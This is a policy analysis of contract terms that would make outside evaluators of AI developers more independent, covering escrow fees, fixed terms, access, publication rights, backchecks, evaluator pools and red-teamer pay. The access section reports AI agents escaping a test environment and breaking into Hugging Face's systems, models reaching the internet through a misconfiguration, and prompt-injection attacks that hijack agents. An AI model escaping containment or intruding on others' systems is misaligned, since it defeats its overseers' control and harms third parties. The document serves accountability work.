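A developer can use the contract to give up some of its power over an evaluator. It can agree to pay before the work starts, not to end the job early, and to let the evaluator publish its findings. It can't set up an independent payer or a lottery for assigning evaluators on its own, because those need a common fund or a law.

The table ranks possible contract terms by the strength of the evidence that they make assessors' reports more accurate. Nobody has tested whether any of them makes AI evaluators more honest, so even the experimental evidence applies only by analogy from other fields. "Package" refers to the Gujarat experiment, which changed several terms at once.

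| Term | Best support | Can one developer and one evaluator agree to it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Backchecks | Experimental (package), observational | In part |
| Someone other than the developer chooses | Experimental (package, laboratory), observational | No |
| Someone other than the developer pays | Experimental (package), observational | No |
| Flat fee that covers the work | Experimental (package) | Yes |
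| Consequences for errors | Observational (timing of accuracy pay) | In part |
| No dismissal | Observational (South Korea) | Yes |
| No other work for the developer | Observational, divided | Yes |
| Fixed length, no renewal | Observational, conflicting | Yes |
| Deep access | Experimental, but about detection rather than honesty | Yes |
| No shares, and a delay before changing jobs | Analogy with audit rules | Yes |
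| Right to publish | Analogy with investor-paid ratings | Yes |
| Delivery to an outside body | Analogy, weak | Yes, if the body agrees |
| Disclosure of the contract | Analogy, weak | Yes |
| Payment in advance | Reasoning about incentives | Yes |

Backchecks come first because some Gujarat auditors became more accurate even outside the new system after checkers visited one of their clients. Choice of evaluator ranks above payment because the studies of bond ratings can't separate the effects of the two, while the drivers who left strict garages show the effect of choice alone. A low rank often means only that nobody has studied the term. Several of the lowest-ranked terms cost almost nothing, which is a good reason to adopt them anyway.

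### The fee

A suitable clause would require the developer to pay the full cost of an agreed test plan to an outside escrow agent before work begins. The agent would then pay the evaluator at set stages, whatever the findings, so the developer could not withhold money after a harsh draft.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests paying the evaluator in three stages: when it completes data collection, when it hands over evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final report. Paying everything on the first day would leave the evaluator with little reason to finish. The agent would need to confirm that the evaluator had followed its plan, not that the developer was satisfied. The proposal also rules out extra pay for finding more failures because that would reward exaggeration.

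The parties should agree on the evaluation plan before the price, since the usual fee in Gujarat didn't cover the tests. They should also set aside some money, perhaps a fifth of the fee, for following up surprising results. The evaluator could spend it without asking the developer. Anything left over would stay in the account for the next evaluation, because an evaluator that could keep it would have a reason not to investigate.

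The contract should treat free use of a model the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes offering all outside assessors payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, with neither contingent on results. Some assessors decline. The developer should grant enough free access at the start to cover the whole plan, and the evaluator should not use that access for other research.

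### A fixed term without dismissal

Under the second main clause, the evaluator would serve for three years. The developer could not end the contract or the evaluator's access early unless an arbitrator confirmed a serious breach, such as leaking the model. Afterwards, the developer could not rehire the evaluator for another three years.

A contract that pays the assessor in advance and bars the client from dismissing it during the term is the closest two parties can come to a common pool. A pool with random assignment makes an assessor's income independent of one client's reaction to a report, and these two clauses do the same, but only until the term ends. In the earlier five-year example, a lenient first report was worth $160,000 to the assessor because it helped protect future fees. If all five years' fees are already in escrow and the client can't dismiss the assessor, leniency protects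 none of that money.

A fixed term and advance payment each give the evaluator weak protection without the other. If the developer promises a fixed term but pays yearly, it can stop paying, and the evaluator would have to sue. If the developer pays in advance but can dismiss the evaluator, it may demand a refund.

The ban on renewal matters just as much. If the client could renew for another five years, leniency could again be worth $200,000 to the evaluator. Making a renewable contract longer increases the reward for leniency.

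Meta has used a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate set of trustees must consent before any contract ends. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so the company may regain influence as the money runs out.

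A developer could also get rid of an evaluator informally by closing its accounts. The contract should therefore treat lost access as a breach, let the evaluator keep its fee, and allow it to publish when and why access ended.

Over a three-year term, the evaluator would see about 18 releases, because leading developers release a new model about every two months. A shorter term would waste more of what the evaluator had learned, and the evidence on rotation is too mixed to justify that loss. The successor could work alongside the evaluator on the last release or two so that less knowledge is lost at the handover.

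The developer still chooses the evaluator under such a contract. It could promise to name every evaluator it approached and explain why talks with the others ended, which would make shopping for a lenient one more visible. It could also appoint several evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks developers to do this and to let evaluators describe where their conclusions differ. That would help readers, but evaluators who all want the same developer's goodwill may share the same bias.

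### Access and release deadlines

Earlier this year, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was done by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Even honest investigators might miss a great deal under those terms.

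A contract should list the model versions, records and staff that the evaluator can access, and set a minimum time for the work. The list should include versions without safeguards and versions from earlier in training. The developer should also promise not to keep the evaluator's questions or train on them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Access to earlier versions also answers part of the objection that outside testing delays releases. If a developer releases a model every two months, a four-week test begun only once the model was finished would take up nearly half the cycle. An evaluator that had followed the model through training could use those last weeks mainly to check what had changed. The contract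 need not let the evaluator block a release, but if the developer releases the model before testing is finished, the evaluator should be free to say so publicly.

Developers may refuse some kinds of access, so it helps to know what can replace them. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of a model's internal activity they could see and how many queries they could make. For measuring bias between two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies told by four large language models, seeing a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another.

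The auditors were simple simulations, and the tests of bias and swapped answers used small models made for the purpose. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator negotiating a contract can accept extra queries in place of internal access when it trusts the developer to supply real answers, but not when the developer's honesty is in question.

The contract also needs a way to settle refusals. It could require a developer that objects to a request to propose an alternative. If the evaluator doesn't accept the alternative, an arbitrator would decide within a few days. An evaluator that still can't see enough should be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would deter unjustified refusals, but it risks a false finding. An inconclusive report is more accurate, and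 it also deters refusals as long as regulators and customers don't treat it as a pass.

Security is the strongest argument for limiting access. In a report from a Google-supported taskforce, Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the job ends. Evaluators can also lose control of what they are testing. OpenAI describes tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates hacking abilities, in which a configuration mistake let models reach the public internet.

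An outside specialist should therefore inspect the evaluator's security before the evaluator starts work. Each person should have only the access their task requires, and that access should expire automatically. But if the developer alone writes the security rules, it can use them to keep the evaluator away from anything embarrassing. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would require an IVO's client to tailor its security rules narrowly to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer and an evaluator could put that standard in their contract now and let the arbitrator apply it.

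### Publication and delivery

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They treated the assessor's own work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential. One excerpt exempted academic findings about publicly available versions of the technology, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know about a danger before release.

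A better clause would give the developer 14 days to point out factual errors and mark passages that contain trade secrets or dangerous details. The arbitrator would settle disputes over those passages. The evaluator could always publish its overall conclusion, list what was redacted, and say whether the redacted material changed the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about the redacted parts, but the developer could no longer suppress the whole report.

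The developer can also soften a report before anyone else sees it. To prevent this, the evaluator could send every full draft and the final report to a government testing institute at the same time as it sends them to the developer. The final version alone would not show what had changed. If no institute will accept the drafts, the evaluator can leave sealed copies with the escrow agent for a later backchecker to open.

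Sending the report to an outside body is a weak protection if that body doesn't check it. Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to both the regulator and the plant, and false passes were still common.

### Backchecks and errors

The developer should keep an exact copy of the tested model for three years, and the evaluator should keep its prompts, settings and the model's answers. Before testing, the evaluator should write down its questions and what would count as a failure, so that it can't adjust the standard to suit the results. Once the evaluator has finalized its files, the escrow agent could choose a fifth of the results at random and use money the developer deposited at the start to pay a second team to repeat those tests.

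Two parties can do this on their own, but one contract will produce too few checks to reveal a pattern of small errors. A common fund could collect enough checks to reveal one.

Penalties are harder to include in a private contract. A developer that can punish the evaluator for mistakes will complain about false alarms but not false passes, so the penalty will make evaluators more lenient. The contract should bar the developer from suing over a harsh finding made in good faith. The evaluator should promise to correct serious errors of either kind within seven days, tell everyone who received the report, and repeat faulty work at its own expense. The person who led the evaluation should sign the report. Heavier penalties, such as removal from a list of approved evaluators, need a fund or regulator to impose them.

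### Other work, shares and jobs

The evaluator should do no other significant business with the developer during the contract or for two years afterwards. This restriction should cover sales partnerships and paid advice on fixing the problems the evaluator finds, since an evaluator paid to help fix a problem has a reason to report that the fix worked.

Nobody on the evaluator's team should hold shares in the developer or its rivals, because someone who owns shares in a rival could profit from an unfairly harsh report. Former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so Brundage and colleagues would ban shareholding only for the people who lead audits and require everyone else to disclose their shares. They also suggest that people who recently left a developer could work on one narrow technical part of an audit instead of leading it. That seems a reasonable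 compromise while the field is so small.

The developer should promise not to recruit anyone from the evaluator's team for a year. The promise must come from the developer because a specialist who broke a similar promise might already have a well-paid new job and little to fear from the evaluator.

Finally, both parties should publish the contract, including the fee and what share of the evaluator's income it makes up. Apollo Research made a start with *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Brundage and colleagues had estimated in January that Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. Unless it has grown a great deal since, a large part of the organisation is working with one developer.

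Disclosing contract terms shows other evaluators what they can ask for, though it doesn't make anyone less biased. A cap on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer would be stricter, but few evaluators have enough clients to meet it.

### What a common pool would cost

Suppose five developers join a pool, and each needs four evaluations a year at $500,000 each. Independent teams backcheck a fifth of the evaluations at $250,000 per backcheck, and administration costs $500,000.

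| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 × 4 × $500,000 | $10.0 million |
| Backchecks | 4 × $250,000 | $1.0 million |
| Administration | | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $11.5 million |

Each developer would pay $2.3 million. A developer just large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the payment would be less than 0.1% of its annual spending. The assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press would collect four to 22 times as much from each of the largest companies.

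Backchecks are a small part of the cost. Repeating all 20 evaluations instead of four would raise each developer's share from $2.3 million to $3.1 million. But the budget has no reserve for accidents or retests and no money for training new evaluators. Adding $1.5 million for these would raise each share from $2.3 million to $2.6 million. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that neither the funders nor the original evaluator control the reserve, so that neither can veto a repeat evaluation.

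### Drawing lots among six evaluators

Suppose the pool has six qualified evaluators, A to F, and a developer needs a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A has a sales partnership with the developer, and B's lead scientist worked there until last month, so the fund removes both. C and D have no biologists. That leaves E and F, each with an even chance of getting the job. If E did the last evaluation and the rules forbid two in a row, F gets it.

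The backcheck then stops being random too, because only E has both the skill to design similar tests and no conflict of interest. E and F would check each other's work on that subject year after year, and each might hope the other would be forgiving.

The example isn't unusual. If each evaluator has a one in three chance of having the right skill and no conflicts, the draw will have at most one name in it 35% of the time. With 12 evaluators, that falls to 5%.

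A small pool also makes it easy for a developer to know whom to please. With four draws a year, a given evaluator has a 52% chance of examining the developer at least once if six evaluators are eligible, and a 94% chance if only two are.

A developer could even shrink the pool of eligible evaluators on purpose, by offering a strict evaluator a small consulting contract or hiring one of its scientists, and then citing the conflict of interest. The fund should therefore forbid evaluators on its list from accepting other work from any member, and ignore conflicts that a developer creates after the list comes out. The developer should be able to object to a chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict or a missing skill.

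### Making a small pool work

Longer terms reduce the cost of changing evaluators. If a newcomer's first evaluation costs a fifth more, drawing an evaluator at random for every job could add as much as $2 million a year, while drawing one for each developer every three years would add about $170,000 a year. But with the longer term, a developer that draws a lenient evaluator keeps it for 12 evaluations.

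Pairing teams uses more of the pool. E or F could lead the biology test, and any of the other three evaluators without a conflict could join as its partner to check the methods and the report's wording. That gives six possible combinations of leader and partner, and each team would see if the other left something out. If the partner cost $250,000, each developer's share would rise from $2.3 million to $3.3 million. A partner without biologists might also defer to the leader on the points that matter most.

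A third option is to let the developer choose the main evaluator and select only the backchecker by random draw. The backchecker repeats saved tests, which requires less specialist knowledge than designing them, so three evaluators could be in the draw instead of one. Developers could keep evaluators who knew their systems, but those evaluators would still have a reason to please the developer, so the backchecks would have to be more thorough.

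Suppose the main evaluator hopes to do one $500,000 evaluation a year for the developer over five years. If leniency raises its chance of getting this work by 40 percentage points, leniency is worth $1 million to it. If caught, the evaluator would lose its place in the pool, where an equal share of the work is worth about $8.3 million over five years. If the fund backchecks a fifth of evaluations and half of those checks expose shading, the expected loss is about $830,000, which is too little to outweigh the gain from leniency. Doing six backchecks a year instead of four would raise the expected loss to $1.25 million, at a cost of $100,000 per developer.

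Government staff could also join the draw. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's technical staff at more than 100 in January, compared with 21 to 50 at METR. Government staff don't need a developer's fees, and they may already have clearance to handle secrets. They would make good backcheckers but should not be the only ones, since governments can have their own reasons to prefer good news.

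With six evaluators, choosing the backchecker at random seems the best place to start, because it is cheap and doesn't require every evaluator to have every skill. Choosing the main evaluator at random becomes more valuable as the pool grows.

### Capture of the pool, and developers that leave

Developers could still control a pool together by voting for a friendly administrator or by keeping fees too low to pay for thorough tests. So neither developers nor evaluators should have a vote, and a public body should approve the budget for several years at a time.

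The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, has one committee to oversee research and another to review it. Both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. An AI fund could similarly pay evaluators without seeing their findings, while a separate body backchecks the work and tells the fund only which evaluators passed. This would make it harder for the fund to punish an evaluator for a harsh report.

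Voluntary pools can work for a time. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association, which grew into today's TÜV inspection companies. AI developers similarly have reason to avoid a disaster that would damage them all, but each also wants to release its model first.

If one of the five developers left the hypothetical pool, the remaining four would each pay only about $25,000 more, because the fund would have fewer evaluations to buy. The fund would survive, but it would no longer pay for evaluations of the developer that most wanted to avoid them. Members should therefore pay a year in advance and give a year's public notice before leaving, and their evaluations should continue during that year.

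Companies can also scale back voluntary commitments without formally withdrawing from them. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues that they fall short of that pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made under a White House accord.

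Only a law can keep an unwilling developer in the pool. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. Developers could meet this requirement through a pool, but unless the law also requires them to join one, each can still hire its own auditor.

### Terms for individual red-teamers

A person who spends two weeks trying to break a model can't negotiate like an organisation, and would gain little from a three-year contract or an arbitrator. A simpler agreement should pay them a flat fee for their time, with the money deposited before the work starts, and a bonus for each confirmed flaw. In the earlier example, better safeguards cut the expected value of a week's bounty hunting from $1,000 to $200. If the contract also pays a flat $4,000 a week, their expected pay falls only from $5,000 to $4,200, so they have a reason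 to keep looking. The flat fee also lets the developer require a log of failed attempts.

Someone outside the developer should confirm the flaws, using criteria fixed in advance. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold is clear, but it excludes flaws that determined attackers could use. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The contract could provide a smaller bonus for such flaws, after enough attempts to measure how often they work.

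The red-teamer should be able to publish a flaw, without details that would help an attacker, once the developer has fixed it or after 90 days if the developer hasn't. The developer should also promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith or close their accounts. Without that promise, an individual who finds a serious flaw has more to fear than an evaluator with a legal department.

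To stop red-teamers from going easy on a model in the hope of more work, the developer could pick them at random from a list of people who have shown they can find planted flaws. Skilled individuals are easier to find than organisations that can examine a whole company, so the choice could stay random even while the pool of evaluators is small. A ban on later jobs would be unfair to people who may have only a few weeks of paid work, so it should be enough for them to disclose their job applications and shares.
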